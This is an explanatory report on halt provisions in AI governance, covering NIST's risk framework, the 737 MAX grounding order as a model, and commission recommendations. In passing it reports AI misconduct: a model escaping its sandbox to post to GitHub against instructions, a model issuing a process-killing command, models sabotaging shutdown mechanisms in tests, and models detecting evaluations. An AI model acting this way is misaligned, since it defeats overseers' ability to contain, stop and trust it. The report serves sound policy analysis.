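# Halt provisions in government AI risk frameworks when catastrophic risks arise

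## What is a halt provision?

A halt provision is a clause that requires or recommends stopping the development, deployment or operation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system under stated conditions. Such clauses appear in laws, government guidance and AI companies' own policies. Many concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at the time. Halt provisions usually address catastrophic risks, such as mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI.

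The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included a sentence about ceasing development in its 2023 AI risk framework. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors. Most such efforts were still voluntary when the review came out, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law.

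### Where in a model's life a stop can fall

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the system after release. The four points that matter for a halt are training, internal deployment, release and operation.

During training, a developer feeds a model very large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The most expensive part, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A developer can halt training by ending a run, pausing it or declining to start it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described two such halts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).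 It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it delayed its largest planned run while smaller ones produced more evidence of how the model would behave. Because a developer can still run the model it has trained so far, OpenAI also paused research jobs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, whether or not it later releases the model to the public. Halting internal deployment means cutting off staff access to the model. OpenAI did this in 2026 with a model it had built to work alone for very long periods (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). In one test, the company told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed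 environment that should have blocked outside access, and then posted the results on the public code-sharing site GitHub. A clause that covers only release would not have applied to this unreleased model, even though its actions reached the outside world.

A developer can withhold a model from release or withdraw it afterwards. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) describes an example of each from June 2026. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the US government's request. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and to a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block a known way around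 the model's safeguards.

Withdrawal prevents new use, but a system already running, such as an AI agent in the middle of a long task, needs to be shut down. A model only produces output, as Perez explains, and a conventional program turns that output into actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. Whoever controls the program can stop the system by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. However, an agent may act through several services at once, and stopping it at one can leave the others running. For its own research jobs, OpenAI has a mechanism that ends a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A developer that has published a model's weights for download has no comparable mechanism, because the copies are on other people's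 machines.

The borders between these points are less firm than they look. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sorts the company's safeguards under three headings: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also uses standard stages, with the caveat that risky properties do not stay within one stage and that tests before deployment are a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it runs. A halt provision tied to a single stage can therefore miss a danger that arises earlier or appears later.

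All of these stops can follow from a finding about a particular system. A moratorium instead halts a whole class of AI work, regardless of findings about any one system in it. A ban on training every model above a certain size until 2030 would be a moratorium. A rule that a developer must stop training a model once it fails a named safety test is a halt provision, and a developer whose model passes can continue.

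### The vocabulary of risk

Catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, and each text sets its own threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which maps the company's practices to European and Californian rules, uses the term systemic risk. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI notes that its other main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently.

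Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation or society is prepared to accept, and residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place. Before restoring staff access to its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions but still missed some, which was the residual risk. One was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI judged all of the residual risk to be low in severity and restored limited staff access. That was a decision about risk tolerance, and someone else with the same evidence might have kept the model switched off.

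A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity, and a significant number of Astra jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

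Thresholds measure what a system can do, while alignment is its tendency to pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers and society intend. The model that posted to GitHub after an instruction to use only Slack was misaligned in that instance. OpenAI says its earlier models gave up when they met the same kind of barrier because they were less persistent and did not manage to find a way through, so their apparent good behaviour may not reflect better alignment. Alignment is harder to write into a halt provision than capability because good behaviour from a weak model is weak evidence of how a strong one will behave.

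### The six parts of a complete provision

A halt provision must provide more than the means to stop something. Perez describes an escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, in which a man fell and his shirt caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him and a marked stop button without pressing it. He died ten days later. Perez argues that stopping is more an institutional practice than an engineering feature, and that the law must settle who may stop what, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. If restarting and enforcement are treated separately, these questions give a halt provision six parts: the trigger, the evidence, the decider, the thing that stops, the restart condition and the penalty for not stopping.

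The emergency order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX has all six. One airliner of this type crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Three days after the second crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, issued the order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), which fills less than two pages of the government's official journal.

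| Part | What it settles | The FAA order of 13 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The finding or event that sets the provision in motion | An emergency in air safety, after two crashes with similarities |
| Evidence | What information is enough to act on | Wreckage and satellite tracking data pointing to a possible shared cause |
| Decider | Who may order the stop | The FAA's Acting Administrator |
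| What stops | Which activities end, and how | Flights by US operators and all flights in US territory; aircraft in the air could finish their journey |
| Restart condition | What someone must show before work resumes | An FAA finding that the ban is no longer necessary to address the emergency |
| Penalty | What happens to those who carry on | Up to $13,333 a flight for individuals and small firms; airlines could lose their certificates |

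On 12 March the FAA's Acting Administrator, Daniel Elwell, was still saying that the agency had no basis for a grounding, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Within a day, investigators learned from the wreckage how the Ethiopian aircraft had been configured just after take-off. The FAA found similarities between the crashes that "warrant further investigation of the possibility of a shared cause", which was enough under the statute, though the agency did not claim to know why either aircraft had crashed. If the law had required an established cause, the aircraft might have kept flying at least until Indonesian investigators published their report in October 2019.

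The order prohibited flights but not manufacturing. It also allowed permits for flights without passengers, for example to reach a storage base or test repairs, and experimental certificates for work on design changes. Such exceptions matter for AI too, because a halt on all work on a model also stops work that might make it safe. When OpenAI moved its paused jobs to more secure systems in August 2026, it prioritized safety and alignment research.

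The order grounding the Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 included almost no detail on how flights could resume, so the conditions came from aviation's existing certification standards. The review took 20 months, and the FAA repeatedly declined to set an end date (FAA, 2021). *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (FAA, 2020) lifted the ban and required airlines to make design changes, complete new pilot training and carry out maintenance before flying the planes again. The FAA also inspected each newly built aircraft individually. AI has no comparable body of settled standards, so an AI halt provision with an equally brief restart condition would leave much more undecided.

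The parallel fails in two other ways. The FAA acted on evidence from two crashes, but a provision against catastrophic AI risk is of little use unless it works before the first disaster. An AI system might also interfere with its own halt, which an aircraft cannot do. Perez cites experiments in which some frontier models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. He acknowledges that these tests were contrived, and they show that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. Drafters of an AI provision still have to ask whether the system could obstruct the halt or distort the evidence for it.

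### "Should", "commits to" and "shall"

Ethiopian Airlines had grounded its 737 MAX fleet before the FAA acted, and other airlines did the same, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding*. MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets* counts more than 40 countries that imposed temporary bans before the United States did. Boeing maintained that the aircraft was safe but recommended temporarily suspending the worldwide fleet, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. A recommendation, a company's own decision and a state's order can all keep an aircraft on the ground, but only the order carries a penalty. AI halt provisions can take the same three forms, and a provision's verb usually shows which one it is.

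The sentence on ceasing development in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) uses "should", which marks it as advice. NIST describes the framework as voluntary, so a developer that disregards the sentence breaks no rule.

The words "commits to", or a plain "we do not", mark a promise, as in OpenAI's statement that it does not deploy High-capability models without sufficient safeguards. A conditional halt commitment is a promise made in advance to stop if a named danger appears before adequate safeguards exist. The more common name is an if-then commitment, though that term also covers promises of milder measures. Such promises are weak because the developer controls them. Under the OpenAI framework, an internal group advises on safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the company's own board oversees the decision. The company can also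 rewrite the framework. Unless a separate law makes the promise binding, a developer that breaks it risks mainly its reputation.

"Shall", "must" and "prohibits" mark a legal obligation. These words are rare in AI governance. Perez surveyed forty instruments and found binding requirements to stop in seven.

Some binding halt provisions place a duty on the company, while others give a public body the power to order a stop. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to suspend it when there is reason to think it poses a serious risk. US aviation law gives the FAA such a power, and an order under it creates a duty for everyone the order covers. A company's duty can take effect before any official has heard of the problem, but it depends on the company noticing and admitting a danger when stopping will cost it money. A state power avoids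 that conflict of interest, but officials need access to the evidence and a clear legal basis for acting on it.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic was weak on both counts. The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the model's safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national-security finding and did not publish the directive. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it did so through a transparent process set out in statute. The 2019 order grounding airline flights came closer to this standard. It cited its legal basis, summarised the evidence, and gave anyone with a substantial interest 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

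## What does the NIST framework say must stop?

The sentence about ceasing development is on page 8 of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a guide for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. NIST, a standards agency within the Department of Commerce, wrote the guide at the direction of Congress under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had also called for NIST to work on AI standards. The guide covers AI in every sector and use, from hiring tools to frontier models.

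The first part of the framework explains how to think about AI risk. The second part, the Core, divides the practical work into four functions. Govern covers assigning responsibilities, Map covers establishing what a system is for and what could go wrong, Measure covers testing it, and Manage covers deciding how to respond. Each function contains numbered outcomes, such as MANAGE 1.1. The halt sentence is in the first part and has no number, so a company can work through every table in the Core without seeing it.

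### The sentence, phrase by phrase

Under the NIST framework, people should stop developing and deploying an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk until they can control that risk. Almost every phrase in this provision leaves something for whoever applies it to decide.

The halt provision applies to AI systems that present "unacceptable negative risk levels". NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. It specifies "negative" because it counts beneficial effects as impacts too. Whether a level is acceptable depends on risk tolerance, which the framework does not prescribe (section 1.2.2). An organisation should follow any limits set by laws, regulators or its profession. Where there are none, it "should define reasonable risk tolerance" itself, so a company may set the threshold for halting its own model.

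NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant harm is imminent, "severe harms are actually occurring", or "catastrophic risks are present". The third applies even when no harm is occurring or imminent. This makes the sentence relevant to frontier AI, because a developer could act on it before the first disaster. However, NIST does not define "catastrophic", and it is unclear when a risk is "present". Many systems have some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe. If any chance counts, nearly all frontier development would have to stop, yet NIST warns in the same section that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive. Readers who take "present" to mean a substantial chance have to decide for themselves what is substantial.

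Once the trigger is met, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner". An appendix defines development as building a model, including training and testing it, so the provision covers models that nobody outside the company has used. Read literally, it also stops the tests that might show whether a model is safe. The provision does not mention operation, which the appendix treats as a separate activity, even though harm that is already occurring will often come from a system in use. "In a safe manner" allows for an orderly stop. For example, a hospital that depends on an AI system might need time to switch to something else.

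The halt lasts "until risks can be sufficiently managed". Because the text says "can be" rather than "are", a developer with a convincing plan might argue that the plan is enough. "Managed" is also loose, since MANAGE 1.3 lets an organisation respond to a high-priority risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. NIST's vocabulary therefore does not rule out managing a catastrophic risk by accepting it, though it would be a stretch to call the risk "sufficiently" managed.

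### What the rest of the framework adds

Other passages fill some of the gaps in the sentence, as the six parts of a halt provision show.

| Part | In the halt sentence | Elsewhere in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unacceptable negative risk, with three examples | Each organisation sets and documents its own tolerance (MAP 1.5) |
| Evidence | Not stated | Regular safety evaluations, and a demonstration of safety for systems to be deployed (MEASURE 2.6) |
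| Decider | Not stated | The organisation's executive leadership takes responsibility (GOVERN 2.3) |
| What stops | Development and deployment | Procedures to deactivate systems (MANAGE 2.4) and retire them (GOVERN 1.7) |
| Restart condition | The ability to manage the risks sufficiently | A decision on whether work should proceed (MANAGE 1.1) |
| Penalty | None | None |

The framework is least helpful when the evidence is unclear. In section 1.2.1, NIST lists reasons why AI risk is hard to measure: experts do not agree on reliable methods, people can game the metrics, laboratory results may not hold in the real world, and some risks stay hidden until a system changes. NIST adds that being unable to measure a system's risks does not imply that they are either high or low. That is logically sound, but it gives developers no default course of action. A company that cannot tell whether its model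 is dangerous could cite the framework to justify either stopping or continuing.

MEASURE 2.6 comes closer to making non-deployment the default. It calls for a system to be "demonstrated to be safe" before deployment, with residual risk that does not exceed the organisation's tolerance. Uncertainty counts against deployment because the developer has to show that the system is safe. The framework does not require a similar demonstration before training begins or continues. NIST allows organisations to choose which outcomes they adopt, so a company could leave out MEASURE 2.6.

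The company's own leaders decide whether to stop. MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments to involve internal experts who did not build the system "and/or independent assessors", so outside review is optional.

MANAGE 1.1 is the Core's closest equivalent to the halt sentence. Under it, the organisation determines whether a system achieves its purposes and whether its development or deployment "should proceed". This decision covers both usefulness and safety, and NIST sets no level of risk at which the answer must be no. The Map function also ends with an initial decision on whether to go ahead, which could prevent a dangerous project from starting.

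The framework's outcomes on switching systems off are more practical. Under MANAGE 2.4, an organisation sets up mechanisms to deactivate systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use", and assigns responsibility for doing so. GOVERN 1.7 adds procedures for retiring systems without increasing risk. A company that has prepared in this way can stop faster. However, MANAGE 2.4 applies only when a system departs from its intended use, and a system can be dangerous without doing so. For example, a model built to help biologists design viruses for gene therapy could work as its developer intended and still be useful to someone making a weapon.

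The framework is voluntary. NIST acknowledges that using it will not by itself create the accountability and incentives required for effective risk management. In 2023, NIST also left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work.

### How the sentence took shape

NIST began consulting on the framework in July 2021 and published its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) that December. The concept paper mentioned catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute (2022), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In its comments on the next version, the institute asked NIST to restore the idea.

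That version, the initial draft of March 2022, raised the possibility of stopping when risks were unacceptable but did not recommend it. NIST wrote that the question in such cases was whether an organisation should design, develop or deploy the system "at all".

The Future of Life Institute wanted clear guidance on when an organisation should stop developing a system or refrain from deploying it. It argued that developers should not subtract a system's expected benefits from its risks, because a large enough expected profit or social benefit could then appear to cancel out a serious danger. The institute suggested that NIST identify a class of unacceptable applications, as a German government commission on data ethics had done. It proposed that a company that exceeded its own risk tolerance would typically make another round of improvements rather than end the project. GovAI, a research nonprofit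 based in Oxford, asked for more emphasis on catastrophic risks to society and a new guiding principle on alignment with human values.

By the second draft, in August 2022, NIST had written a halt sentence. It differed from the final one in several ways:

- The draft applied in "some cases" where a system presented "the highest risk". The final version applies wherever the risk is unacceptable. This is an improvement, because every organisation has a highest-risk system, even if all its systems are harmless.
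- In the draft, the three examples read as a complete list. NIST later put "such as" before them, which leaves room for other triggers, but it also limited imminent impacts to "significant" ones.
- Under the draft, work could resume once the organisation could sufficiently "mitigate" the risks. NIST changed this to "manage", the looser term.

The sentence also moved from the section on risk tolerance in the draft to the one on risk prioritisation in the final version. A reviewer from Avanade, a technology consultancy, had objected that priorities come from measuring risk and not from tolerance. The same reviewer asked for simple guidance on how to set a tolerance, but the final version still leaves that to organisations.

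NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists more than 70 organisations and individuals, including DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), a letter from five researchers affiliated with the university, quoted the halt sentence and asked NIST to keep it. As a precedent, the researchers cited NIST's existing guidance on security risks, whose impact scale includes a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society. They did not ask NIST for a numerical limit, because they accepted that risk tolerance would depend on context and regulation.

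The letter also questioned a line in the Core about showing that a "deployed product" was safe, which could imply that testing can wait until after release. The final text refers to the system "to be deployed", which puts the demonstration of safety before release.

Four of the five, Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, had written detailed guidance on catastrophic AI risks earlier that year, and the letter drew on it. The guidance is meant to help ordinary risk assessments cover such risks. It recommends considering a system's other foreseeable uses, including deliberate misuse, as well as its intended purpose. This matters most for general-purpose models, because an assessment of one intended use could miss the dangerous ones.

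Another concern is a system that pursues its goal in a way its designers did not want. The letter cites social-media algorithms that learn to maximise engagement by promoting extremist content. The four authors expect this problem to grow as systems become more capable, and the letter proposes that developers ask what harmful behaviour an objective could encourage. This guidance helps developers find catastrophic risks, which they must do before they can act on the halt sentence, but it does not specify how large a risk must be to justify a halt.

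In its response, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, proposed adding a paragraph about low-risk uses just before the paragraph that contained the halt sentence, but did not propose changing the sentence itself. It did object to strong language elsewhere, complaining of an "alarmist tone" in a passage on bias. Perhaps it saw little reason to contest a voluntary provision whose trigger each company defines.

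The Federation of American Scientists praised NIST for encouraging developers to maintain the ability to shut systems down. The federation wanted NIST to rename the safety section "Safety & Value Alignment" and add a description of the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals humans intend. NIST kept the title "Safe" and did not add the description. Developers can still treat misalignment as a risk under the framework, but the safety section contains no instruction to look for it.

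### What the generative AI profile adds

In July 2024, NIST released a profile that applies the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile strengthens the halt sentence by suggesting that companies plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable negative risk. A company that follows this advice decides how it would stop before it is under pressure to continue.

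The profile also changes the third example from catastrophic risks that are "present" to large-scale risks that "could occur". The new wording avoids the question of when a risk is present, but it still needs a threshold because almost anything could occur. Other suggested actions add some of the missing detail. Before developing a highly capable model, a company would plan how to test for misuse related to biological and other weapons, and how to respond to the results. It would also set criteria for deactivating a system. Like the framework, the profile is voluntary, and each company still chooses its own limits.

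### One model, two reasonable decisions

Suppose a developer is still training a model when tests suggest that it could seriously help with a biological weapon. People with basic biology training produce better plans for growing a dangerous virus when they use the model than when they use only the internet. Filters block most such requests, but testers occasionally get past them. Nobody knows whether the plans would work in a laboratory.

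On one reading of the halt sentence, training and release should both wait until the company has better safeguards or evidence that the plans do not work. A biological attack could kill very large numbers of people, so the risk is catastrophic in size. NIST's third example requires only that a risk be present, and the tests have given the company good reason to think there is one. The filters do not reliably contain it. MEASURE 2.6 also requires the company to show that the model is safe before deployment, which it cannot do.

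Another reader concludes that work can continue. The tests measured written plans, but carrying out an attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. NIST says that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high, and that eliminating all risk is not a sensible aim. The company has documented its tolerance, added filters and recorded the residual risk, as the framework recommends. This reader judges that the remaining risk is acceptable and that the halt sentence therefore does not apply.

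The two readers' estimates can be far apart and still be compatible with the test results. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a successful attack would kill a million people. The first reader thinks the model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack each year, or an average of 100 deaths a year. The second thinks the added chance is 1 in 10 million, or an average of one death every ten years.

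Even if the company had set a numerical limit, such as an average of one death a year, the first reader would still stop and the second would still continue. They would also need a rule for what to do when the evidence supports such different estimates, for example that the developer must stop unless it can show that the risk is below the limit. The framework contains neither a limit nor such a rule for development.

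NIST's definition of development includes testing, so withholding a model from release while a small team continues to test it in a secure setting is not quite what NIST recommends. Many developers would look for a middle course like this, and it might well be the most sensible response.

### Legal weight

The framework can gain some legal weight through state safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it follows a recognised standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. Colorado's legislature included a similar defence in its 2024 AI act, but postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect.

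A defence of this sort gives companies a reason to follow NIST's guidance as a whole, including the suggestion to prepare a plan for a halt, but it does not make "should cease" a duty. If a company continued to develop a model despite evidence of a catastrophic risk, the state could argue that the company had not substantially complied. The company could answer that it had set a risk tolerance and stayed within it. Such a dispute may never reach a Texas court, because the Texas act mainly prohibits intentional abuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A developer that carelessly created a catastrophic risk might not violate the act, and would then not need the defence.

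### The revision

NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice at the top of the online *Executive Summary*. These instructions affect some parts of the framework, such as a group of outcomes on workforce diversity, but NIST could carry them out without changing the halt sentence, which mentions none of the three subjects.

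In June 2026, NIST's main page for the framework still offered version 1.0 for download and noted that a revision was under way. It listed no draft of the new text, so it is unclear whether the revision will keep the halt sentence. The page also included an announcement of a concept note, published in April 2026, for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. The revision's version number will give some indication of how much has changed, since NIST would number a minor revision 1.1 and a major one 2.0.

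The next version may also have a different name. On 9 November, NIST (2026) used the term "super intelligence", or SI, when it announced a draft report that classifies attacks on machine-learning systems and ways to limit the damage. The draft, which is open for comment until 18 December, covers security and does not revise the risk framework.

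## What have government commissions and expert panels asked for?

Since 2021, most government commissions and expert panels on advanced AI have recommended monitoring, testing and research without naming a finding that should stop development. The main exception is a 2024 plan commissioned by the US State Department, which proposed a legal limit on the computing power a developer could use to train a model. None of the reports is binding, though legislators have turned some of the advice into law.

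### General AI and "justified confidence"

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the defence act for fiscal year 2019. According to NSCAI's *Preface*, its task was to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security. The 15 commissioners came from technology, business, universities and national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Their final report, published in March 2021, sets out a strategy for "winning the AI era" and recommends that the government double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reaches $32 billion.

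Only a short passage of NSCAI's report deals with AI that could handle as wide a range of tasks as people can. In that passage, in the background section *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the commissioners wrote that advances in AI could bring "leaps in capabilities", and that new policies and technical work might then be needed to keep systems "aligned with goals and values, including safety, robustness, and trustworthiness". They asked the government to monitor progress, invest in the technology and attend to policy with that aim.

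The reference to alignment was a late addition. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) called breakthroughs in general AI "decades away and in no way guaranteed" and urged the United States to keep working towards them. The passage did not mention alignment. Even in the final version, a leap in capabilities triggers no automatic response. If a model made such a leap before anyone knew how to align it, the government would have a reason to spend more on alignment, but the commission had not advised it to stop work on general AI.

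*Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the seventh chapter of the NSCAI report, gives more detail on evidence. It takes the phrase "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as the grounds for such confidence. Under that standard, the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds must be. An agency that uses AI to sort maintenance records would therefore need less evidence than one that uses it to identify targets.

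The commissioners found that the test methods for older military systems could not provide these grounds, and that agencies had no common measures of trustworthiness. They recommended:

- research into new ways of testing AI, with continuous testing inside the Department of Defense
- standards, performance metrics and tools from NIST, which the agency would refresh regularly
- monitoring of systems as they run, and designs that limit the damage when a component fails
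- a review mechanism for the most sensitive or high-risk systems, and policies that let individuals raise concerns about irresponsible development.

A review mechanism could become a way to stop a project, but the commission did not specify when reviewers should refuse permission. It told officials to decide for themselves how much confidence in a machine is enough in the circumstances. Similarly, NIST later left each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. The chapter covers systems that national security agencies build or buy, so it would apply to a private company's frontier model only when an agency wanted to use the model.

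Six months later, the British government was more direct about the danger, writing in its *National AI Strategy* (2021) that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The strategy's practical commitments were modest. The Office for AI, a government unit, would coordinate assessments of long-term risks, and the government would track progress in AI more precisely and quickly. Ministers set no level of risk at which work should stop and no standard of alignment that a developer should meet.

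They did mention one power to intervene, under the National Security and Investment Act, which they planned to use against risks from "a small number of potentially concerning actors". The act lets ministers block or unwind deals such as company takeovers. Ministers could use it to stop such an actor from acquiring an AI developer, but it gives them no general power to end a training run at a company that isn't involved in a deal.

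### Firmer limits on weapons

NSCAI was more willing to set limits on weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it asked the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. According to a note to the commission's summary of the chapter, AI could still help with tasks such as early warning. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop", and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

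The commission also endorsed the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. As the commissioners described it, senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon when development begins and again before the military fields it, and any change to how the weapon operates requires further testing. Work therefore needs permission to start, whereas under NIST's halt sentence, work continues until someone finds an unacceptable risk.

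The commissioners wanted some missions to work in a similar way. Where feasible and necessary, a person would have to review the weapon's status at set points and authorise its next actions before the mission could continue. A weapon that spent a long time in a city might need more of these points than one under the sea, where conditions are more predictable and there are fewer people. The commissioners did not want a person to approve every step, partly because commanders might then turn to unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

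The military can impose such controls fairly easily because it owns the weapon and commands the people who use it. The commission proposed nothing similar for companies that develop general AI.

The commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, so a treaty might either be unclear or restrict weapons the United States already had. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because foreign inspectors would need access to a weapon's code at short notice to check whether it was autonomous, and few states would agree to that. The commissioners expected promises from Russia and China to be empty, so a ban would mostly restrain countries that obey international law. They were open to narrower agreements once inspectors could verify them, and recommended research on verification.

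Human rights and arms control advocates doubt that fully autonomous weapons would reliably comply with the laws of war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. The commission answered that commanders could use them lawfully if developers had designed and tested them properly. But in its chapter on justified confidence, the commission considered testing inadequate for AI.

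NSCAI acknowledged that the nuclear pledge would be unverifiable too, but still supported it. The commissioners argued that countries with some confidence in each other's restraint would have less reason to build risky automated launch systems. The commission probably also treated the pledge differently from a weapons ban because human authorisation was already US policy, so the United States would give up nothing if Russia broke its word. Under a ban, it would give up systems that the commission considered valuable. A halt on frontier AI resembles the ban in this respect, because a country that stopped would lose something if its rivals secretly continued.

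### A legal limit on training

The State Department commissioned *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI* (2024) from Gladstone AI, a small US company that advises on AI risks. The report carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the department or the US government. Three people wrote it over more than a year and spoke to more than 200 government employees, experts and workers at frontier AI companies, according to Slashdot's *US Must Move 'Decisively' To Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, which quotes an article in *TIME*. The report compares the potential effect of advanced AI on global security to "the introduction of nuclear weapons".

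The plan covered two dangers: people using AI as a weapon, and developers losing control of it. It proposed that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, which could, for example, be just above the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers who stayed under the limit but exceeded a second, lower threshold would need the agency's permission to train and deploy new models.

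The upper limit is a moratorium because it would stop even a safe model, but it would not have to be permanent. The agency could raise the limit once there was enough evidence that the most advanced existing models were safe, and lower it if those models turned out to have dangerous capabilities. The plan also called for federal funding of alignment research, which could help produce the evidence needed to raise the limit.

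Computing power has an advantage as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas many capabilities become apparent only afterwards. But it is an imprecise measure of danger. A large model might be harmless, and better training methods let developers achieve the same capabilities with less computing power. A limit that was reasonable in 2024 would therefore allow increasingly capable models unless the agency kept lowering it. The agency would still have to decide what counted as enough evidence of safety.

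Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told *TIME* that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit. If Congress had enacted it at the suggested level and the agency had never raised it, training the next generation of larger American models would have been illegal.

### Disclosure and shared evidence

Later panels focused on getting better information. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened a working group in September 2024, when he vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, led the group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outside researchers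 have legal protection when they test models, and that employees be able to report dangers. It also proposed a system for reporting harmful incidents after release. California has since put some of these ideas into law.

The working group did not recommend a halt or take a position on particular bills. Its thresholds would determine which developers had to meet extra requirements. It considered computing power a useful measure for this purpose, preferably combined with others such as a model's capabilities or its effects after release.

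The group thought governments could act before a disaster happened. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would cause extensive harm. It also cited signs that some models behaved deceptively or could detect when they were being tested. Both behaviors make a developer's own test results less reliable as evidence of alignment, which supports the group's call for outside scrutiny. The group did not say what officials should do if that scrutiny revealed a catastrophic risk.

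The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence on the same problems. Thirty nations commissioned the first edition, published in January 2025, at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The 2026 edition says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous capabilities before release. The writers deliberately do not recommend policies, so the absence of a call for a halt does not mean that they considered and rejected one.

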